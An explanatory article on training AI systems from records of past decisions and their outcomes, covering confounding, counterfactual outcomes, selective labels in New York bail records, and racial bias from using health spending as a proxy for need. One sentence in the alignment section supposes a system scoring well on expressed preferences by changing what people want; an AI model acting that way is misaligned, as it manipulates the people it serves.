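# Building datasets of past decisions and their effects on people to train AI systems

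## What a record of decisions and outcomes contains, and what a system can learn from it

Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and lenders make millions of decisions about people, and most of them keep files. A file usually records the decision, some facts about the person and sometimes what happened afterwards. Developers have trained AI systems on such files for years, mostly to predict outcomes such as who will miss a court date, develop sepsis or drop out of school. A more ambitious use is to teach a system to weigh its own effects on people by training it on many past decisions and what happened to the people they affected.

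Such a dataset is made up of decision records. Each record contains the circumstances *x*, which are what the decision-maker had on file about the case; the decision *a*; and the outcome *y*, which is what happened to the person afterwards, whether or not the decision caused it. At an employment office, *x* might be a jobseeker's age, schooling and months out of work, *a* might be whether the person got a place on a training course, and *y* might be whether they have a job a year later. The label is the value that developers train a system to predict or favour. It is often *y*, but it can also be the decision *a* or a score that somebody adds to the record later.

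Real datasets often lack one of the parts. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a working paper on automated decisions in public institutions, Liu, Raji and colleagues point out that the typical dataset has only x and y and omits the decision.

### Why train on consequences

Developers have two obvious alternatives. They could ask people what they prefer, or they could write down rules.

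*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes most work on alignment (the project of getting AI systems to act in line with human values) as an attempt to match people's preferences. It argues that this is a mistake outside narrow tasks, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Preferences therefore shift with context and over time, which makes it unclear which ones a system should serve. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system can score well on satisfying expressed preferences by changing what people want. A system could influence some outcomes in the same way, since a person's reported contentment is about as easy to change as a stated preference, but it is harder to change whether someone has a home or a job through persuasion alone.

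Written rules have a different weakness in that they need not aim at any outcome. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Johnson and Zhang of how agencies rank applicants for housing vouchers. The priority categories combined local ties, health needs and ideas about who deserves help, and were not based on any formal account of how tenants would fare.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two pioneers of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), make the most forceful case for learning from consequences. They object to training on human ratings, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An expert who rates a piece of health advice judges it without seeing its effect on the patient. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" and argue that it limits performance, because a system cannot discover a better strategy that its raters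 fail to appreciate. They would instead use "grounded rewards", signals that arise from the environment after the action, such as a resting heart rate, an exam result or a user's own report of how bad a headache is.

That argument is mainly about capability and is weaker on welfare. Silver and Sutton list pain and hunger alongside profit, likes and income as available signals, and someone still has to choose among them. They suggest users' goals and feedback could guide the choice. A reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, shares much of their picture of future systems but flatly denies that anyone already knows how to make such systems care about human welfare.

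### Three things to learn from the same 200 records

In an invented example, a charity has 200 applicants and can offer help to some of them. Its caseworkers grade 100 as having good prospects and 100 as having poor ones. A year later the charity checks who is doing well.

| Prospects | Decision | People | Did well | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Help | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Good | No help | 10 | 8 | 80% |
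| Poor | Help | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Poor | No help | 70 | 28 | 40% |

A system could learn to predict what the caseworkers decided. They helped 90% of the applicants with good prospects and 30% of the others, and a system that imitates them will do the same, regardless of whether the help did any good. Models of this kind can be very accurate. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur to predict more than 10 million choices, good or bad, that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one experiment.

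The system could instead learn to predict what happened, E[Y | x], the average outcome among people with circumstances x. Of the applicants with good prospects, 89 in 100 did well; of those with poor prospects, 43 in 100 did. These forecasts hold only while the charity keeps helping the same share of each group. Assuming the gaps in the table really are due to help, the right figures become 80 and 40 if the money runs out and the charity helps nobody, and 90 and 50 if it helps everybody. Liu and colleagues call prediction from pooled history brittle for this reason. They cite Koepke and Robinson's term "zombie predictions" for risk scores that don't account for recent bail reforms and so overstate the danger defendants pose.

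Pooling the two groups makes help look more effective than it was. Of the 120 people who got help, 96 (80%) did well, compared with 36 (45%) of the 80 who did not get it, a gap of 35 points. Within each group the gap is 10 points. The other 25 points come from the caseworkers' habit of helping people who would probably have done well anyway. People's prospects are a confounder, a factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome and so distorts the apparent effect of the decision.

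A system that is meant to weigh its effects on people needs estimates of how each decision would change the outcome, but developers often settle for a forecast of the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of the harm this can do. A hospital wants to spare end-stage cancer patients needless radiotherapy, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts from past records that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so these patients lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients who would benefit and giving it to those who do not. The untreated patients die even sooner, which widens the difference in survival between the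 groups. When the hospital checks the model again, it separates long from short survivors at least as well as before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a class of models can behave like this. They also prove that a model whose probabilities match the observed frequencies both before and after the hospital starts using it is useless for decisions, because its use has changed nobody's outcome.

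### The outcome nobody sees

Describing the effect of a decision requires notation for outcomes that did not happen. Y(a) denotes the outcome a person would have under decision a. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) treats these outcomes as separate random variables, one for each available action, and notes that clinical trials, marketing and policy-making all have this structure. If 1 means giving help and 0 means not giving it, each applicant has both a Y(1) and a Y(0), and the effect of help on that applicant is Y(1) − Y(0).

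The charity sees only one of the two outcomes for each applicant. For an applicant who got help, y equals Y(1). Y(0) is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened to the same person under a different decision, and more careful record-keeping does not recover it.

The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) gives a toy population of 20 relatives of Zeus for whom both outcomes are known: whether each would die with a heart transplant and whether each would die without one. Ten would die with a transplant and ten would die without one, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant kills six people who would otherwise live and saves six who would otherwise die. With real patients, even a perfect randomised trial would find the average effect of zero but could not, in general, identify those twelve people. The realistic target is therefore E[Y(a) | x], the mean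 outcome if everyone with recorded circumstances x received decision a.

### When the records are enough

Records suffice to estimate that quantity under two main conditions. There must be no unrecorded confounder: among people with the same x, who got which decision must have nothing to do with how they would have fared under either. With A for the decision as a variable and ⊥ for "is independent of", this is

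Y(a) ⊥ A | x

There must also be overlap, meaning that similar people received different decisions. For every x that occurs, each decision needs some chance of having occurred too:

P(A = a | x) > 0

If both hold, and if a stands for the same thing in every record and one person's decision does not alter another's outcome, then

E[Y(a) | x] = E[Y | A = a, x]

The left side describes a world in which everyone with circumstances x received a. The right side is an average that anyone can compute from the file. Each prospects group makes up half of the charity's applicants, so helping everyone would give 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% doing well, and helping no one would give 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. This method, which statisticians call standardisation, weights each group by its share of the whole population. The pooled comparison instead gave the good-prospects group three quarters of the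 weight among people who got help and an eighth among those who did not.

A well-run randomised trial guarantees both conditions by design, but ordinary records do not. No analysis of the 200 entries can establish that the caseworkers had no other reasons for their choices. Suppose 24 of the applicants with poor prospects have family to fall back on, which the caseworkers learned over the phone and never wrote down. All 24 do well, with or without help. A quarter of the other 76 do well, also with or without help. If the caseworkers helped 10 of the 24 and 20 of the 76, then 10 + 5 = 15 of the 30 who got help do well, and so do 14 + 14 = 28 of the 70 who did not. These are the figures in the table, yet help made no difference to anyone in that group. Hernán and Robins concede that observational data cannot settle whether such a factor exists, so analysts have to assume that it does not. In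 *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) mention social workers who weigh what they hear on calls and doctors who use test results as they come in, information that never reaches the model.

Anyone with the records can at least check for overlap. The charity left only ten people with good prospects without help, so its estimate of how such people do without help depends on ten cases. Eight of them did well. If only six had, the estimated effect of help in that group would be 30 percentage points instead of 10. If the charity had helped all 100 people in the group, it would have no one to compare them with. An institution that follows its own rules exactly therefore produces records with no overlap, and a system can learn very little from them about the alternatives.

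Recording more about each case is the natural remedy for hidden confounders, but it makes overlap worse. The more the file contains, the better it predicts the decision, and the fewer pairs of similar people remain who got different decisions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) presents this as a tension between assuming no hidden confounders and assuming overlap. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) analyses a strict form of overlap, in which the chance of each decision stays a fixed distance away from zero and one. As the number of recorded traits grows, this condition forces the average difference between the treated and untreated groups, taken across all the traits, towards zero. Groups that doctors or caseworkers have deliberately sorted are unlikely to be that similar.

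Still, records are sometimes enough. In *End-To-End Causal Effect Estimation from Unstructured Natural Language Data*, Dhawan and colleagues (2024) used language models to turn free text into data for causal estimates. They compared the estimates with randomised trials on six datasets, four of them real, and the estimates fell within 3 percentage points of the trial results. The method makes usable records much cheaper to assemble, but it still assumes the same conditions, and its estimates can't be checked this way where no trial exists.

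### Why a good outcome does not show a good decision

Outcomes can be a poor basis for labelling past decisions as good or bad when training a system to favour the good ones. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, explains that the outcome usually depends on how some uncertainty resolves, which the decision-maker does not control. A decision can also be sound given what the person knew and still be labelled bad because the label reflects other information. Helzner allows that outcomes can measure the quality of decisions under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities. Some controlled settings come close to meeting these assumptions, but a busy welfare office probably does not.

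In a scenario from psychology, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Even if the life expectancy of 70 doesn't already account for those deaths, he can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it, so having it is a reasonable bet. But outcome labels would mark at least 8% of such decisions as mistakes.

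People also judge a decision partly by how it turned out. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) asked 692 participants to rate a decision to operate from −3 to 3. When a physician had made the choice, the average rating was 1.81 among those who read that the operation succeeded and 0.45 among those who read that it failed. A gap remained even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Asking people to grade decisions once the outcome is known therefore does not remove luck from the labels.

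Luck averages out over many cases, but confounding remains however much data is collected. If the two conditions above hold, survival rates under each decision, across thousands of patients with the same x, are good evidence about which decision is better for such patients. The mistake is to judge a decision by the outcome in a single record.

### Annotators, settings and measurements

The other possible answer key lists correct choices instead of outcomes, and someone has to write it. Helzner wanted one for a study of insurance claims but judged that he could not produce a credible one, because experts are expensive and the key would vary with the experts he asked. The same problem affects any dataset labeled by people (annotators), because the labels depend on who the annotators are and what information they saw.

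Context is a second difficulty, since the same entry in a file can stand for different decisions in different places. Liu and colleagues report that "supervised release" before trial means electronic monitoring in Cook County, while a pilot in Queens offered counsellors and social services. A dataset that pools the two gives different treatments the same value of a. Effects can also depend on who else gets help. If the charity's coaching wins one applicant a job that another would have had, each applicant's outcome depends on the charity's decisions about others.

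Records also seldom measure directly what people care about. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish the target of interest, Y*, from the recorded Y that a model predicts. Y is a proxy for Y*, as re-arrest is for reoffending, medical spending is for medical need, and an annotator's rating is for the toxicity of a comment. Institutions mostly collect data for billing and administration, so the available proxies are the ones that suited those purposes. A proxy can even move in the opposite direction from the target, as when a treatment programme improves a patient's health but raises the cost of their care. For some people, the record contains no outcome because the decision prevented it. For example, a court that jails a defendant until trial never finds out whether that person would have come back if released.

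## Bail decisions in New York City: outcomes known only for people who were released

After an arrest in New York City, a judge usually decides within a day or so whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm trained on the city's records could make this decision better than judges do. Bail suits such a study because judges make the same choice many thousands of times a year, and the court soon finds out whether a released defendant returns to court.

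### What the file holds

The study covers arrests between November 2008 and November 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a decision on pretrial release. The researchers built their model on the file's records of each defendant's age, current charge, past arrests and convictions, and earlier failures to appear in court. They left out race, ethnicity and gender. Judges had most of the same information and could also see the defendant in court. A digest of the study by the Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, gives demeanour as an example of something that can influence a judge but is not used in the model.

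Judges can release a defendant outright or set bail at various amounts, but the researchers looked only at whether the person got out, so anyone who could not raise bail counts as jailed. By that definition, 73.6% of defendants were released. Of those, 15.2% later missed a court date, and the police arrested 25.8% again before the case ended. The main model predicts missed court dates, which the Bureau calls the only legal basis for release decisions in the city's non-felony cases.

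For the remaining 26.4%, nobody learns whether they would have appeared in court if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Labels are selective when a dataset contains outcomes only for people who received a particular decision. Lenders have the same gap for applicants they reject, as do welfare offices for applications they never investigate.

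Bail is easier than the charity example in one respect. Both of a charity applicant's possible outcomes were uncertain, but a jailed defendant misses no court dates, so Y(jail) is zero for everyone and the effect of release on missed court dates equals Y(release). A system that predicts Y(release) correctly therefore also predicts the effect of the decision. However, Y(release) is missing for the defendants judges jailed, whom they considered bad risks partly for reasons not recorded in the file.

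Suppose two groups of 19-year-olds come to court with the same short criminal record. Judges release those who bring their parents and jail those who come alone, but the file does not mention parents. A model trained on the released group learns that 19-year-olds with short records reliably return to court, so it will recommend releasing the others too. Testing the model on more released defendants will not expose the mistake, because the test data contain nobody from the jailed group.

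### The simulated gains

Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model on some of the released defendants and tested it on others. The model's predictions differed most strikingly from the judges' decisions for the defendants with the highest predicted risk. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court.

The researchers then simulated a rule that ranks all defendants by predicted risk and releases those at lowest risk. If the rule jails as many people as the judges did, missed court dates fall by 24.7%. If missed dates stay at the same level as under the judges, the rule can jail 41.9% fewer people. The paper describes the first figure as a reduction in crime, but that figure measures failure to appear.

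Such a rule releases some people whom judges had jailed, so the simulation estimates their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files. This assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the judges' decisions and the outcomes, which is false for the two groups of 19-year-olds. The second figure depends more on these estimates than the first, because the rule has to release about 85% of all defendants to cut jailing by that much.

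A simulation also assumes that the court will follow the ranking. Liu, Raji and colleagues warn that judges who disagree with the aims of a risk tool may ignore it. Where jail populations fell after courts adopted such tools, prosecutors were often changing their practices at the same time, which makes the tools' effect hard to isolate.

### The contraction method

Lakkaraju and colleagues devised a check that doesn't use released defendants' outcomes to fill in those of detained defendants. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others and on defendants being assigned to judges largely by chance.

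In an invented example, two judges each receive 1,000 randomly assigned cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 180 fail to appear. The algorithm ranks those 900 by risk and hypothetically jails the riskiest 200. Their outcomes are recorded because the judge released them, and 90 of them failed to appear. That leaves 700 people released and 90 failures to appear. The strict judge also releases 700 of 1,000 people, so the two results are directly comparable.

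| Who decides | Cases | Released | Failures to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 1,000 | 900 | 180 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 1,000 | 700 | 90 |
| Strict judge | 1,000 | 700 | 120 |

With the same number of people in jail, the algorithm's choices produce a quarter fewer failures. The algorithm could instead be used to jail fewer people while matching the strict judge's 120 failures. Getting there from 180 means preventing 60. Failures make up 45% of the 200 people the algorithm picked out, so detaining about 133 of them would be enough, even if they were chosen at random. About 767 people would then be released instead of 700.

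Unrecorded information does not invalidate this comparison, because the strict judge could see which defendants had brought their parents, was free to use that knowledge, and still had more failures.

The comparison depends on the two judges having similar defendants. If the strict judge worked in a borough with more serious cases, the 120 failures might reflect the caseload. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared judges who sat in the same place at similar times. Release also has to mean the same thing whichever judge orders it. Finally, the method needs a lot of data. With 1,000 cases per judge, a gap of 30 failures is only a little over two standard errors, so the researchers pooled judges into five groups by leniency.

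In the New York records, stricter judges drew their extra detainees from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than jailing only the next-riskiest people. If they had followed the model's ranking, they could have prevented the same number of missed court dates with roughly half as many extra detentions.

Contraction gives better evidence than the simulation, but for a narrower claim, because it can only shrink the group that the most lenient judges released. The 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail throughout the calculation. Contraction can therefore show that an algorithm is better at choosing whom else to detain, but not that it could safely release people whom even lenient judges jailed.

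If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, comparing judges can't show how those defendants would have behaved if released. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using the experts' unanimous decision as the label in such cases, provided there is reason to think the agreement comes from expertise. Other researchers have asked doctors to guess the missing outcomes of patients. Both methods record a person's judgement in place of an observed outcome.

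### How far the hidden outcomes could move the answer

An analyst can also bound the failure rate without assuming anything about the jailed defendants. If the court had released all 1,000 of the lenient judge's defendants, at least 180 would have failed to appear, because 180 of the released defendants did. If all 100 jailed defendants had come back, the overall failure rate would have been 180/1,000, or 18%. If none had, it would have been 280/1,000, or 28%. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range, because its width is the share of defendants who were jailed.

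The strict judge's records give a much wider range, from 12% to 42%. With random assignment, both ranges describe the same population, so the true rate must lie in both, and the strict judge's cases don't narrow the estimate further. The release and failure rates from the New York study give a citywide range of about 11% to 38%.

Analysts can tighten such bounds by assuming a limit on how much the jailed defendants differ from the released ones. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) sets this limit with a number Γ. Among people with the same recorded circumstances, the odds of failure for those jailed must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for those released. Suppose the lenient judge's defendants all have the same recorded circumstances. Of those released, 20% failed, which is odds of 1 to 4. With Γ = 2, the odds for the jailed group can be anything from 1 to 8 up to 1 to 2, so between 11 and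 33 of the 100 jailed defendants would have failed if released. The overall rate is then between 19.1% and 21.3%. This range is much narrower than 18% to 28%, but only because of the choice of Γ, which has to be based on knowledge from outside the records.

Comparing the accuracy of two rules can be easier than measuring the accuracy of either. Suppose an existing rule wrongly predicts the behaviour of 200 of the 900 released defendants, and a new rule is wrong about 140. Including the 100 detained defendants, whose outcomes are unknown, the existing rule makes between 200 and 300 errors and the new rule between 140 and 240, so the ranges overlap. But if the rules disagree about only 40 of the detained defendants, the new rule can make at most 40 more errors than the existing one in that group. Since it makes 60 fewer among the released defendants, it must make at least 20 fewer overall.

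Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) turn this idea into a general test in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. They fill in every missing outcome as if the existing rule had been right, which is the hardest case for any alternative rule. If an alternative still makes fewer errors for each of two groups, without widening the gap between their selection rates, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes actually were. They also show how to construct that alternative. Their result requires records that include both good and bad outcomes for every kind of person. It also treats a needless detention and a missed court date as equally serious errors, which many people would reject for bail.

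Average error rates can also hide a model's worst mistakes, which may be concentrated among the people whose outcomes are unknown. Mansouri studies tail loss, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, where the loss for one case is the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. In data on 2012 applications to the lender LendingClub, a model that gave defaults extra weight had the lowest tail loss of three models on the loans the company had issued, at 0.661. When tail loss was estimated for all 390,644 applicants, the same model had the highest of the three, at 0.813, compared with 0.733 for the best. This reversal is suggestive at most, because 180,903 of the applicants had credit scores at which the company had made no loans, so their estimated outcomes are extrapolations.

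Mansouri's test on issued loans is more convincing because Mansouri knew the true repayments and deliberately hid about 55% of them. An analyst who assumed that hidden loans behaved like visible loans with the same information on file would have ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. With the correct Γ of 3, the bounds ranked the models correctly in 37 of the 60 comparisons at the 5% tail and left the other 23 undecided.

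Mansouri ranks the missing outcomes an institution could recover by how much uncertainty about the model's loss each would remove relative to the cost of recovering it. Recovering about 16% of the hidden repayments in this order removed a median 61% of the uncertainty in the estimate, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. A hospital could use the method to decide which patients to trace after they moved to another provider, but a court could not use it for jailed defendants because no record exists of what they would have done if released.

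### When a model chooses its own future data

The University of Chicago Crime Lab later built a risk tool for New York City (discussed in Ludwig and Mullainathan 2021). Once judges rely on such a tool, its scores influence whom they release, and therefore which outcomes its developers can use to retrain it.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a simple example of how retraining only on accepted applicants can go badly wrong. A lender has two kinds of applicant, all of whom would repay, and only 10% are of the first kind. The model has a single adjustable number, which sets how strongly it favours the first kind over the second. If the lender could see all the outcomes, retraining would set the number to zero. But it lends only to the favoured 10%, all of whom repay, so each retraining pushes the number towards its maximum. The model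 ends up predicting with the highest confidence it can express that the other 90% will default, although none of them has ever received a loan.

The proposed remedy is to keep rejected applicants in the training data and give each a range of possible repayment probabilities instead of an outcome. Training then minimizes a pessimistic estimate of the model's error over that range. The range narrows if applicants with similar files repay at similar rates, because accepted applicants then provide some information about rejected ones. In a simulated loan market with 400 rounds of retraining, this method performed almost as well as a system that had access to every outcome. Adding data from earlier rounds without the ranges gave almost the same results as training only on the latest accepted applicants.

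The assumption about similar files is the weak point. If the lender applies a strict cutoff, it is impossible to tell from accepted applicants alone how quickly repayment rates change beyond it. In one version of the experiment, the researchers estimated this from a small set of applicants the lender had accepted at random.

A court that wanted the same information would have to release some defendants it would jail if it followed the model. Those defendants would gain their freedom, but releasing them may put other people at risk, so it is harder to justify than making a few bad loans. Changes in the law sometimes provide the information instead. Yale Scientific described a New York reform, in force from January 2020, under which people arrested for nonviolent crimes were released without bail regardless of their risk score. Such a reform shows what happens when the kinds of people judges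 used to jail are released, though it also changes the conditions under which everyone is released.

Selective labels can hide unfairness as well as error. Under one common fairness standard, people who would return to court should have the same chance of release in every group. A court that checks this using only the defendants it released will find a release rate of 100% in every group, and therefore no gap, regardless of whom it detained. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that, under two other standards as well, the absence of a gap among accepted people does not guarantee its absence in the whole population.

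### What the label leaves out

Even if outcomes were known for every defendant, a system trained only to minimise missed court dates would jail everybody, because a jailed defendant never misses court. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this by fixing either the number of people in jail or the number of missed dates. They cannot determine from their data how many missed court dates would justify jailing one more person.

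Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) used the chance assignment of judges in Philadelphia and Miami to estimate the effects of pretrial detention. They found that it made conviction more likely, mostly through guilty pleas, and reduced later employment. The New York label doesn't record these harms. Even if the number of detainees stays the same, the total harm can change depending on who is detained, because a week in jail may harm some people much more than others, for example if they lose a job.

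If the label included jobs, a forecast of what released people do would no longer be enough to estimate the effect of the decision, so bail would lose what made it simpler than the charity example. Jailed people also have a later work history, which may be better or worse than the one they would have had if released.

Missing court also differs from committing a crime. Some defendants flee, but others forget the date or cannot get time off work. In New York City experiments with people facing low-level charges, text-message reminders cut missed court dates by about a fifth. A system trained on records in which the only options are jail and release cannot learn that a reminder would have been enough. Re-arrest is closer to what the public fears, but it depends partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop.

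An algorithm can look better than a judge only because it pursues a single goal while the judge balances several. Kleinberg and colleagues call this error "omitted-payoff bias", and they checked two of the likeliest other goals. One was preventing violence, which a judge might put ahead of preventing missed court dates. The simulated rule reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. The other was limiting racial disparities in jail. When the researchers constrained the rule so that it would not increase the share of black and Hispanic people among those jailed, it still cut missed court dates by more than a fifth.

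They also trained a second model to predict the judges' own release decisions. Following that model's predictions gave better results than the judges had achieved, which suggests that much of what sways a judge in a particular case, perhaps including demeanour, is noise rather than useful private information. Courthouse News reports a later estimate by Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

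These replies make it hard to believe that concern about violence or race explains the judges' choices. They are a much weaker response to a judge who releases a risky defendant because that person would lose a home or custody of a child if jailed. To test whether judges make such exceptions wisely, researchers would need to know what happened to the defendants' homes and families, which the bail data don't record.

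## Health-care spending as a measure of need: an outcome that was recorded but was the wrong one

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses help from a team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to pick candidates. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools. It was sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*.

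The algorithm predicts how much a patient's care will cost over the next year. Its inputs come from the previous year's insurance claims and include age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race. Insurers record what they paid for every patient, so no outcomes are missing, as they are for jailed defendants in bail records.

Cost is two steps removed from what a hospital needs to know. Ideally, the hospital would rank patients by how much the programme would improve their health, which is the effect of the decision to enrol them. Health systems instead assume that the sickest patients will benefit most, so they rank patients by predicted need. Developers then use cost as a proxy for need.

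### Equal costs, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White and no other race. The hospital automatically nominated patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

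The researchers linked each score to insurance claims, which gave the patient's costs, and to electronic health records, which gave diagnoses, blood test results and blood pressure. People with high scores were offered the programme, and a large improvement in their health could have made accurate predictions look wrong. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect on health.

They then compared Black and White patients with the same score R. In the sense they used, a score is unbiased for an outcome Y if

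E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

When Y was cost, the algorithm nearly passed the test, because Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 the following year, compared with $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

When the outcome was health, the same score did not correspond to the same result for Black and White patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function, and more severe diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that the difference in diabetes severity alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

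Both results can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A simple comparison of spending would not have shown this, because Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540) but also had more illnesses (1.90 against 1.20).

### Need filtered through access

If Y* is the cost of all the care a patient needs and s is the share of that care the patient gets, the recorded cost is

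Y = s × Y*

Suppose Anna and Beth are equally ill, and each needs $10,000 of care a year. Anna lives near a clinic and gets 90% of it. Beth struggles to get time off work for appointments and gets 60%. Their recorded costs are $9,000 and $6,000, so a programme for patients with predicted costs of at least $8,000 accepts Anna and rejects Beth. Beth would get the same score as Anna only if she needed $15,000 of care. So among patients with equal scores, those with worse access are sicker, the pattern the researchers found at the hospital.

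The cost predictions in this example are already exactly right, so a more accurate model would not help Beth. The ranking is distorted because s differs between patients. If everyone got 60% of the care they needed, access would be poor, but ranking patients by cost would still give the same order as ranking them by need.

All the hospital's patients had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap there. Obermeyer and colleagues point to problems with transport, work and child care, and to distrust and discrimination within the health system. In a trial they cite, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

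A single share s is a simplification, because poor access can also raise some costs. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which people may need because they did not get treatment earlier.

Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the bias, because the bias was in the label. Adding inputs can make it worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two models trained to predict cost on a synthetic version of the hospital data. One used all the available inputs, and the other used only measures of current health, without past costs or demographics. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs enrolled more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

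If two patients have the same diagnoses, the one who cost more last year may have better access to care. Including past cost in a model then improves its forecast of future cost (the proxy) but worsens its estimate of need (the true outcome). Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this for an input that enters the model linearly. Leaving the input out reduces the average squared error for the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is correlated in opposite directions with the proxy and the true outcome, or is uncorrelated with the true outcome. Developers can check the input's correlation with the proxy in their data, but they usually have to make assumptions about its correlation with the true outcome.

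### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

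| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, yet the proportion of Black patients among those selected nearly doubled between the model trained on total cost and the one trained on chronic conditions. The patients selected using chronic conditions accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, but almost the same amount of avoidable costs, which a care programme has the best chance of reducing.

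The study's headline figure is higher than the 26.7% in the table. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the original algorithm's 97th percentile, and the researchers estimate that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5%. They calculated this by replacing White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The calculation uses health data from the year the algorithm was predicting, which no model has in advance, and it never brings in sicker White patients from below the cutoff. The result measures the size of the disparity, but the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label would achieve.

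Doctors had the final say on many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had filled the same places at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

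The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the inputs and the training method the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, and they planned to include improved labels in a future version of the product. Such labels measure need better than cost does, but they do not measure how much a patient would gain from the programme.

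### Cost labels and audits since 2019

*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) still describes predicting future expenses as a common way to choose patients for care management, although its source is the 2019 study. There is more recent evidence that the industry values cost prediction. Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* (2025) reports a study in which AI models identified 41% of high-cost patients, compared with 29% for traditional methods. A model can be good at identifying high-cost patients and still have the same bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

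Cost is easier to defend as a label when the purpose is to set payments. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, predicts spending to decide how much to pay the private insurers that cover more than half of its members. Even for this purpose, Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* warns that forecasts based on past spending can perpetuate disparities in access to care.

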